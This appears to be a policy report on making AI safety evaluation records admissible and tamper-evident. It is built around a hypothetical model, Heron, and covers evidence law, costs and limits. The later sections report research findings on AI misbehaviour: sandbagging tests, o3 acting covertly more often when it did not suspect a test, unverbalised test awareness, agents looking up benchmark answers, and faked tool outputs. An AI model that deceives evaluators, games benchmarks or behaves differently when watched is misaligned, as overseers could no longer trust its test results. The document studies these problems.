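It is harder for a developer to rely on its own log. The rule that lets the state use the developer's statements against it doesn't let the developer introduce them in its own favour. The developer would need the business-records exception, and the state would argue that a company with a release at stake had a motive to record a low score.

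The state could also offer the log only to prove that the developer had received a score of 52% before it announced 38%. The hearsay rule would not bar this use, because the state would be showing what the developer knew, not that 52% was correct. That knowledge could matter a great deal under a law like California's, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A signed and dated receipt for the log would be better evidence of it than all 100 transcripts.

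### Expert reliability

A jury can't tell from a log what 52 correct answers mean or whether the grading was right, so both sides would call experts. Rule 702 lets an expert testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judges to consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. If a biologist had re-marked a sample of the answers, as one did for run 7, the state's expert could give the judge an error rate. Without such a check, the expert would have to ask the judge to trust the grading model.

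Standards and general acceptance are weaker points, because most of the guidance on AI testing is new, voluntary or still in draft. The developer could also argue that the tests lack proven links to real-world danger. How much that matters depends on what the state wants to prove. An expert needs a sound marking method to testify that run 8 produced 52 correct answers, but needs evidence that the questions measure the relevant ability to testify that Heron could help a novice make a weapon. The state's lawyer would be wise to rely on the first claim as far as possible.

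Missing runs matter because expert testimony must be based on sufficient facts or data. If the developer's expert defended the 38% after seeing only the lowest of five runs, the state could ask the judge to exclude the testimony. A register of all runs would give the state grounds for that request.

The judge examines the expert's method and can admit the testimony without agreeing with its conclusion. The Court in *Daubert* expected parties to challenge shaky but admissible testimony through cross-examination and contrary evidence. The jury would therefore consider many of the developer's complaints about run 8 when deciding how much weight to give the testimony.

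### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it's unclear whether it applies when a party offers AI output through a witness who only ran the system. The committee on evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as expert testimony. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until 16 February 2026.

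Some commentators said there was no problem to solve. One witness in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched for cases in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none as of January 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the draft would make courts apply expert standards to routine items such as surveillance footage. Others worried about how much hiring technical experts would cost poorer litigants.

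The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee has not released it for comment. On 15 October, the committee heard from technical and legal experts who, according to Baker Botts, struggled to distinguish AI output from the ordinary use of software. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even before that report, the Texas Law Review essay estimated that the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

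The draft would affect only part of run 8. Heron's answers fall outside it because they are what the run tests, and the state wouldn't offer them as expert opinion. The draft would apply to a grading model's verdict that answer 58 is correct, since a biologist who gave the same verdict in court would have to satisfy Rule 702. An AI-written summary of the transcripts would raise the same problem.

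The draft's explanatory note is useful even if the rule never takes effect. It would have judges consider which records the AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. It would also have them consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing side has access to it. A lawyer could already ask these questions about a grading model in an ordinary dispute under Rule 702, and an evaluator that kept only the marks could not answer them well.

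### Gaps in custody and lost records

If the log of run 8 spent a weekend on a laptop in an unlocked office, the developer probably couldn't keep it out of evidence for that reason alone. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court repeated that gaps in the chain of custody "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility". It added that the prosecution doesn't have to call everyone who handled an item.

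A gap in the custody record lets the developer tell the jury that anybody could have opened the log file. But a gap over a weekend hardly matters if the file still matches a digest that a third party received on Friday evening. Files have an advantage here over a bag of powder, which offers no equivalent proof that its contents stayed the same during a period its handlers can't account for.

In *Melendez-Diaz*, prosecutors had proved that a substance was cocaine with sworn certificates from laboratory analysts who did not testify. The Court's main ruling was that this violated the defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. The right applies only to criminal trials, so it wouldn't help a developer facing a civil penalty, but it could apply if prosecutors charged fraud, as they did in the Industrial Bio-Test case.

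An expert who marked answers for the prosecution would probably have to testify, even if she had signed her marks with only a staff number. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using a substitute expert to present an absent analyst's statements to the jury. Furman reports that lower courts disagree on whether a substitute may rely on the absent analyst's report without disclosing it, though most seem to think the substitute may not. Routine marks made before any investigation are more likely to be admitted without testimony from the person who made them, because nobody made them as evidence against a defendant.

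Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with electronic records that no longer exist. It applies if a party should have kept them for a lawsuit that it was in or could foresee, failed to take reasonable steps, and left the other side with no way to replace them. The judge's response then depends on harm and intent:

- If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion.
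- If the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, or may even decide the case against that party.

Suppose Heron's developer automatically deletes server records after 90 days. If the records for run 8 were deleted before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, the state would have no remedy under this rule. If the state had already written to announce an investigation and nobody switched off the automatic deletion, the judge could order measures to cure the harm. The jury could be told to assume the records were unfavorable to the developer only if somebody left the deletion running in order to get rid of them.

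The committee that drafted the rule noted that breaking a separate legal duty to keep test records doesn't by itself prove that a party failed in its duties in the lawsuit. The rule also doesn't apply if the state can get the missing records elsewhere. With an encrypted copy in a separate archive, the state would still have its evidence and the developer would avoid a penalty for losing it.

### Presumptions in EU law

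Each EU member state's courts follow their own rules of evidence. But a 2014 regulation called eIDAS, on electronic identification and trust services, gives certain signatures and timestamps the same legal effect everywhere in the EU. Those from "qualified" services have the strongest effect. A qualified provider has passed an independent audit, and a national supervisor has put it on an official list.

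| Qualified service | Legal effect | Possible use for run 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Equivalent to a handwritten signature | The expert signs her marks |
| Electronic seal, the version for organisations | Courts presume that the data are intact and come from the named organisation | The evaluator seals the log |
| Electronic timestamp | Courts presume that the date and time are accurate and the data are intact | An outside authority stamps the root |
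| Electronic ledger | Courts presume that the entries are intact and in their true order | The evaluator registers each run |
| Electronic archive | Courts presume that the data are intact and of the stated origin while the provider keeps them | A separate custodian stores the transcripts |

The last two entries come from an amending regulation, (EU) 2024/1183, which took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a ledger is broad enough to cover a transparency log as well as a blockchain. The presumption applies only if qualified providers create and manage the ledger, so it wouldn't apply to a public log run by volunteers.

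A presumption changes who has to produce evidence. If the evaluator sealed and timestamped the log of run 8 with qualified services, the developer would need evidence, such as proof that the sealing key was stolen, to argue that someone had altered the log. With ordinary services, the evaluator would have to persuade the court that the seal and timestamp were reliable.

A court can't reject a signature, seal, timestamp or ledger entry merely because it is electronic or not qualified. A signature made through Sigstore with an email login would therefore be admissible, but it wouldn't be equivalent to a handwritten one. That requires a qualified signature, which involves a certified signing device and stricter checks on the signer's identity.

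None of these presumptions covers what happened before the log was sealed, so the harness should seal it automatically as each run ends, before anyone can edit it.

### England and the Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found the requirement unsatisfactory, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The courts then fell back on an older presumption that machines such as traffic lights were working correctly.

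Unreliable computer records can lead to wrongful convictions, as they did with Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, largely because Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. Defendants who blamed the computer had no access to the error records held by Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, and so had little chance of proving a fault. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch records remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament, unusually, quashed hundreds more by statute.

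Digests held outside Fujitsu might have exposed later changes to Horizon's stored records, but they would not have exposed the bugs. The defendants most needed the list of known errors, which they did not have but the Post Office and Fujitsu did.

If the evaluator used Inspect for run 8, the developer could find dozens of recording and scoring faults in Inspect's public change history and use them to raise doubts. With a private harness that had just as many faults, the developer might find none, and the court would presume that the harness worked. The presumption therefore favours the party that hides its errors, unless the court orders disclosure. A court would do better to treat a missing error history as a reason for doubt.

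Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption was still law when that consultation closed. The ministry wanted any new rule to focus on evidence generated by software and to exclude routine material such as text messages. Such a rule would treat parts of an evaluation log differently, because Heron's answers resemble stored messages, while a grading model's marks are generated by software.

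### Before a regulator

Regulators usually apply looser rules of evidence than courts do. In a formal hearing before a US federal agency, the Administrative Procedure Act allows any oral or documentary evidence, although the agency should exclude what is irrelevant or repetitive. Hearsay can be enough to support a decision. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a denial of disability benefits that rested on written reports by doctors who had not testified. The claimant could have called them as witnesses but didn't.

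The European Commission has similar freedom when it enforces the AI Act. In competition cases, the EU's courts have held that parties may prove facts with any kind of evidence and that the evidence should be judged by its reliability. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The developer can challenge any fine in the EU's courts.

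Admissibility is therefore a small obstacle before a regulator, and the records' value depends almost entirely on how much weight the official gives them. The official would probably consider an unsigned log from an evaluator, but the developer could still argue that nobody knows who edited it. The outside digest and the matching server records are at least as useful before a regulator as in court. In the United States, however, a state attorney general who wants a penalty under a law like California's has to ask a court for it, so a file that satisfied the investigators would then face the court's stricter rules.

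### Secret evidence and the right to test it

The developer is entitled to see the evidence against it, but the transcripts of run 8 contain hazardous biological information, and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions from developers. Under Civil Rule 26(c), a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees a document and for what purpose. In software disputes, these orders often let the opposing company's outside lawyers and experts read source code on a computer with no network connection, but bar the company's own engineers from seeing it.

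A similar order could let a biologist hired by the developer read all 100 transcripts and grade them again without taking a copy. The developer's staff would get redacted versions. If the evaluator had built its Merkle tree from small salted parts, the staff could at least check that the visible passages belonged to the original log.

American criminal law already has a model for material that is too harmful to copy. A federal statute keeps sexual abuse images of children in the custody of the government or the court during criminal cases. The defence may not have a copy as long as the defendant, the lawyers and their expert get ample opportunity to examine the images at a government facility. Another statute, the Classified Information Procedures Act, lets a judge replace secret documents with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. If no summary is adequate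 and the government refuses to disclose the documents, the judge can dismiss the charges.

Courts have also limited what a company can withhold as a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a man facing a murder charge in New Jersey wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked him to DNA on a weapon. The program's maker called the code a trade secret, but an appeals court granted access under a protective order because the defence needed to test the program's reliability. By the same reasoning, a developer that disputed the marks in run 8 should get the grading model's instructions and version, and a chance to run the model on test answers.

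The usual imbalance between the state and the defendant is partly reversed in the Heron case, because the developer has the model, the servers and the expertise, while the state may have little except the evaluator's log. If the developer claims that its servers sent run 8 to the wrong model, the state's expert will want to replay some of the answers on the real Heron. Civil Rule 34 lets a party inspect and test relevant things the other side controls, so a judge could allow this on the developer's premises. If the developer has deleted the model, the state may have to rely on Rule 37(e) instead.

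### Which measures help at which hurdle

| Measure | Where it helps most | Where it adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Digest registered outside on the day of the test | Answering a claim of later tampering, and making gaps in custody harmless | Hearsay and expert reliability |
| Evaluator's signature | Proving the source when no witness is available | US admissibility, if the engineer can testify |
| Qualified seal or timestamp | EU courts, where it shifts the burden to the challenger | US courts, which have no matching presumption in the federal rules |
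| Developer's matching request records | Proving that the exchanges took place, and replacing a lost log | Whether the marks are right |
| Attestation from secure hardware | A dispute over which model answered | Hearsay, and any fault in the approved software |
| Register of all runs | Showing that an expert saw enough data, and exposing selective reporting | Authenticating a single log |
| Grader's records and an expert's re-marking | Rule 702, and cross-examination about the score | Proof that nobody later changed the file |
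| Public log with several witnesses | A claim that the log's operator showed people different versions | Most cases in which a trusted timestamp already exists |

In a US court, the first digest and the developer's request records offer the most protection against an accusation of forgery. Attestation may need its own expert witness, because a judge is unlikely to accept a signed statement from a chip without an explanation, and the developer could cite the cheap physical attacks on enclaves.

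Parties to civil cases often save time by agreeing that each other's documents are genuine. If the developer accepted the records of run 8 as genuine, most of the cryptographic evidence would be unnecessary, and the lawyers would argue about how the answers were marked. An evaluator with a timestamped log would then gain more from having a second biologist re-mark the answers than from adding a second signature.

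## What would a complete chain cost, and would it be worth it?

An evaluator with a limited budget may have to choose between a second biologist, a better archive and another week of testing. To price these options, suppose an outside evaluator asks Heron 400 biology and chemistry questions, five times each, and gives it five attempts at each of 20 cyber tasks. That makes 2,000 answers and 100 cyber attempts.

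### The price of the test itself

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a harmless stand-in for the 400 questions. OpenRouter, a company that relays requests to AI models, publishes a *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard that lists what each model costs to run. In November 2026, the seven highest-scoring models cost between 2.1 and 33 cents per question, so 2,000 answers would cost $42 to $660. Assuming a grading model costs as much per answer as Heron does, the total would double.

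For the cyber tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the average price, 100 attempts would cost $1,000, which brings the model fees for the whole evaluation to roughly $1,100 to $2,300. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar figure, a median of roughly $800, for running one agent through eight benchmarks.

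Published figures for staff time are much scarcer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before a shared harness cut the time to hours. The other staff figures below are assumptions, as are the prices of $1,000 for a day's work and two cents a month to store a gigabyte, and the five-year storage period.

### A minimum, a middle and a full version

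In the minimum version, the evaluator keeps full logs, computes their digests, and has an outside authority timestamp the root as each run ends. It also keeps a numbered list of all runs and signs the report. None of this requires the developer's help. At an assumed four bytes per token, a cyber attempt that uses all 50 million tokens would fill 200 megabytes, so 100 attempts would fill 20 gigabytes. Much of that is the same conversation, resent to the model at every step, and Inspect's newer storage format could shrink the total to about 2 gigabytes. Five years of storage would cost $24 at most. Writing the scripts might take a week, and each evaluation would then need about two days of record-keeping.

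In the middle version, the evaluator also files its plan before getting access to Heron. The developer signs a statement identifying the model's version and hands over its own list of requests, and an outside inspector reads a sample of the transcripts. The reading takes the most time. The inspector might sample 59 of the 2,000 answers, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer if 5% are altered. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 15 hours.

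Cyber transcripts take longer to read. Kapoor and colleagues logged 2.5 billion tokens in 21,730 attempts at their tasks, or about 115,000 tokens per attempt. At three words for every four tokens, that is about 86,000 words, or nearly six hours of reading. An inspector who skips repeated text might need two hours, though the longest attempts could take far more. Reading 20 of the 100 transcripts would then take 40 hours. If five of the 100 had been altered, the inspector would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one. The whole inspection would take about seven working days. The evaluator and the developer might each spend another four days on the plan, the exports and the matching of records. Disk images of the practice machines, at 10 gigabytes each, would add 1.2 terabytes.

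The full version adds attested execution, with the model, the harness and the practice network all running inside enclaves. The developer also keeps an encrypted copy of Heron, which would take 2 terabytes if the model has a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each. Asad and Grunseid found that enclaves slow recent chips only slightly if the software is well configured. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a slowdown of 4–8% on the older H100. Schnabl and colleagues had expected a production system on GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary computing.

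But the evaluator would need a machine to itself. Eight H100s for a week would cost $3,360 at $2.50 per chip-hour, the rate used in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face. Engineers would cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues report thin documentation and a lack of easy-to-use software, so the table assumes 80 days of extra set-up and ten more days per evaluation. The estimate is also hypothetical until developers agree to run their models this way.

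| | Minimum | Middle | Full | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2–20 GB | About 1.2 TB | About 3.2 TB | Arithmetic, with assumed disk and model sizes |
| Extra computing | Almost none | Almost none | About $3,400 | Arithmetic from a published rate; one week assumed |
| Staff time per evaluation | 2 days | 17 days | 27 days | Assumption |
| One-off set-up | 5 days | 5 days | 85 days | Assumption |
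| Cost per evaluation, without set-up | About $2,000 | About $18,500 | About $34,000 | Arithmetic from the rows above |

The staff estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even so, the minimum version would cost about as much as the model fees, and the middle version would cost several times more, mainly because of the time people would spend reading.

### What each version would catch

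| Failure | Minimum | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the log after the test | Exposed, if the edit came after the timestamp | Exposed, and the developer's records help to show what changed | As in the middle version |
| The evaluator hides a run | Missed, unless the run is on the list | Exposed, unless the developer helps to hide it | As in the middle version |
| The developer serves a different model | Missed | A false signed statement, which an investigator could later disprove | Exposed, if the hardware is sound |
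| The agent fakes a tool's output | Missed, unless a reader notices | Perhaps found in the sample | Perhaps found in the sample |
| The grader accepts cheating | Missed, unless a reader notices | Perhaps found in the sample | Perhaps found in the sample |
| The budget is too small | Visible in the settings, but nothing flags it | The inspector can object | The inspector can object |
| The model suspects a test | Visible only if the log includes its reasoning and the model writes its suspicion down | The same, with a better chance that someone reads it | The same |

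The full version costs nearly twice as much per evaluation as the middle version but hardly improves on it in the last four rows. Its main benefit is better evidence of which model answered.

These versions also assume an outside evaluator, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations it maps from 75 system cards internally. When a developer tests its own model, the middle version no longer has two independent sets of records, because one company holds both. An outside timestamp and an outside inspector would still help, but someone has to ensure that the developer timestamps every run, not just the runs whose results it likes.

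### Are altered records the main problem?

The strongest objection to this spending is that evaluation results mostly go wrong for reasons unrelated to custody. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 gives two examples, and a digest or a signature would not have helped in either.

In one UK AISI cyber range, a tenfold larger token budget improved performance by up to 59%. If that is a relative gain, a model that completed 30% of an attack with the smaller budget could complete almost 48% with the larger one. An evaluator who tested only the smaller budget could honestly sign the 30% figure.

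AISI's work with Irregular indicates roughly how large the error could be. Each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, halving the budget would lower a score slightly more than secretly changing five marks in every hundred. AISI warns that its samples are small and that the pattern may not hold outside cyber tests.

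The other example is Apollo's check of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model seemed to suspect it was being tested in 52% of samples, against 0% in the comparison condition. According to the system card, as quoted in the forum thread *GPT5.5 released*, it answered 99.6% of the questions on that task correctly, but in some samples it called the exercise a sandbagging test.

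A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 acted covertly. When researchers removed the reasoning in which o3 suspected a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An accurate record of a test can therefore give a poor picture of how a model behaves elsewhere, though this experiment tested for deception and doesn't show how much a biology score would change.

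Upgrading from the minimum version to the middle one would cost about $16,500. With that money, Heron's evaluator could instead raise the token limit on the cyber tasks tenfold, which would cost no more than about $10,000 if fees rose in proportion, and pay a biologist for six days of re-marking. Good test material can cost far more than either. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder version of one cyber benchmark would require unpublished software weaknesses, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

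### What good records contribute

Evaluators usually find such errors by reading records. AISI could plot success against budget only because it knew how many tokens each attempt had used. Apollo found the signs of suspicion in the model's reasoning, and a log of only the final answers would have given no cause for concern.

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks and found problems that were not apparent from the scores. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The team also found, after paying for the runs, that one of its own harnesses had leaked data, and threw out those results. On another benchmark, the instruction not to guess made some models withhold correct answers, so their scores were too low.

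But an unsigned log would have served just as well in all these cases, so this reply supports keeping full logs and reading them, not making them tamper-evident. Text logs also have limits. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's internal activity suggested awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote the suspicion down in only 0.8%. Finding the cases missing from the transcripts requires access to the model's internals.

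Tamper evidence has to be justified by its value in disputes. A research group that finds a fault in its own logs has no reason to doubt that the logs are its own. A developer facing a penalty has a reason to doubt the logs, or can at least claim to, and so does an evaluator accused of exaggerating for publicity. Under a law with a maximum penalty of $1 million, such as California's, the middle version would pay for itself if it raised the chance of proving a serious violation by about two percentage points (1.85% × $1 million = $18,500). This is a crude measure, but the harm from wrongly releasing a dangerous model could be much larger than any fine.

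The known failures of 2026 mainly involved faulty set-ups, faked tool outputs and cheating by models, not people editing finished logs. This is only weak evidence that nobody edits logs, since most evaluators have no way to detect it. Regulators did not know how bad Industrial Bio-Test's studies were until they asked for the underlying records.

The two sides of this argument conflict less than they seem to. Digests and timestamps add almost nothing to the cost once an evaluator has full logs, so there is little reason to leave them out. The middle version is a harder choice because it takes expert time that could go into a better test. It makes sense where a result decides whether a developer can release a model or weaken its safeguards. For a routine test, a bigger budget and more careful marking are probably worth more. The full version is worth trying on a few tests, but making it a standard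 requirement would mean spending a great deal to establish which model answered, when replay or a signed digest can often do that well enough.

### Results that nobody acts on

A sound, undisputed result can also be ignored. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for responses to 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

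The study counts only public responses in which the company explicitly credits the finding, so a developer that quietly fixed the problem would count among the 86%. The true rate of inaction may be much lower, but the record doesn't let outsiders tell. A cheap remedy would be to add one entry to the chain. Within, say, 60 days of a serious finding, the developer would sign a statement of what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing, and register it under the same run. The evaluator could then test whether the fix worked. The Belfer Center study likewise concludes that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

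### Undeserved authority

A signed report with a column of digests looks rigorous, so a hurried reader may take the signature as approval of the test. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) raises the same concern about its own system, which produces hardware-backed proof that an agent's safety filter ran. The filter can still make mistakes, so the paper warns that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

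*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies and that the organisations that carry them out are less independent than they claim. Someone who accepts that argument will expect better record-keeping to make matters worse, because a company could point to a flawless record of a test that was too weak to find anything. A developer might also offer an evaluator signed server records instead of the two extra weeks the evaluator needs.

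The evaluator can reduce the risk by including the test's weaknesses in the signed entry. Heron's entry should give the token limit and state whether scores were still rising when attempts reached it. It should also give the share of samples in which the model appeared to suspect a test, and the number of transcripts that a person read. Anyone who cites the signature would then be citing a record that includes these limitations. A company could still quote only the favorable results, but others could easily show what it left out.

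### The burden on small evaluators

Axios reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. Two days of record-keeping would take up half of a four-day window. But most of the work for the minimum version can happen outside that window. The evaluator can write the plan beforehand and the report entries afterwards, and software can handle the hashing and timestamping during the test.

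Money is the other constraint. In the May 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the speaker estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new models might cost millions of dollars a year. Hugging Face's article says that academic groups and AI safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ability, and calculates that repeating Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 study eight times would cost about $320,000. It adds that evaluators could save money by sharing full logs, because several groups now pay for much the same runs. Hazardous biology transcripts would have to stay among vetted evaluators, who could rely on each other's files more readily if they could check that the files were unaltered.

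If regulators or developers made the middle version a condition for every outside test, they would probably drive out some of the small groups whose independence is most useful. The maintainers of Inspect and similar harnesses could reduce that risk by building in digests and timestamps, which would save each evaluator the week of set-up. Developers could also pay for their own exports, since they already hold the data. A public or pooled fund should pay for the inspector's seven days, because an inspector paid by the developer would have the same conflict of interest as many of the evaluators whose work they check.
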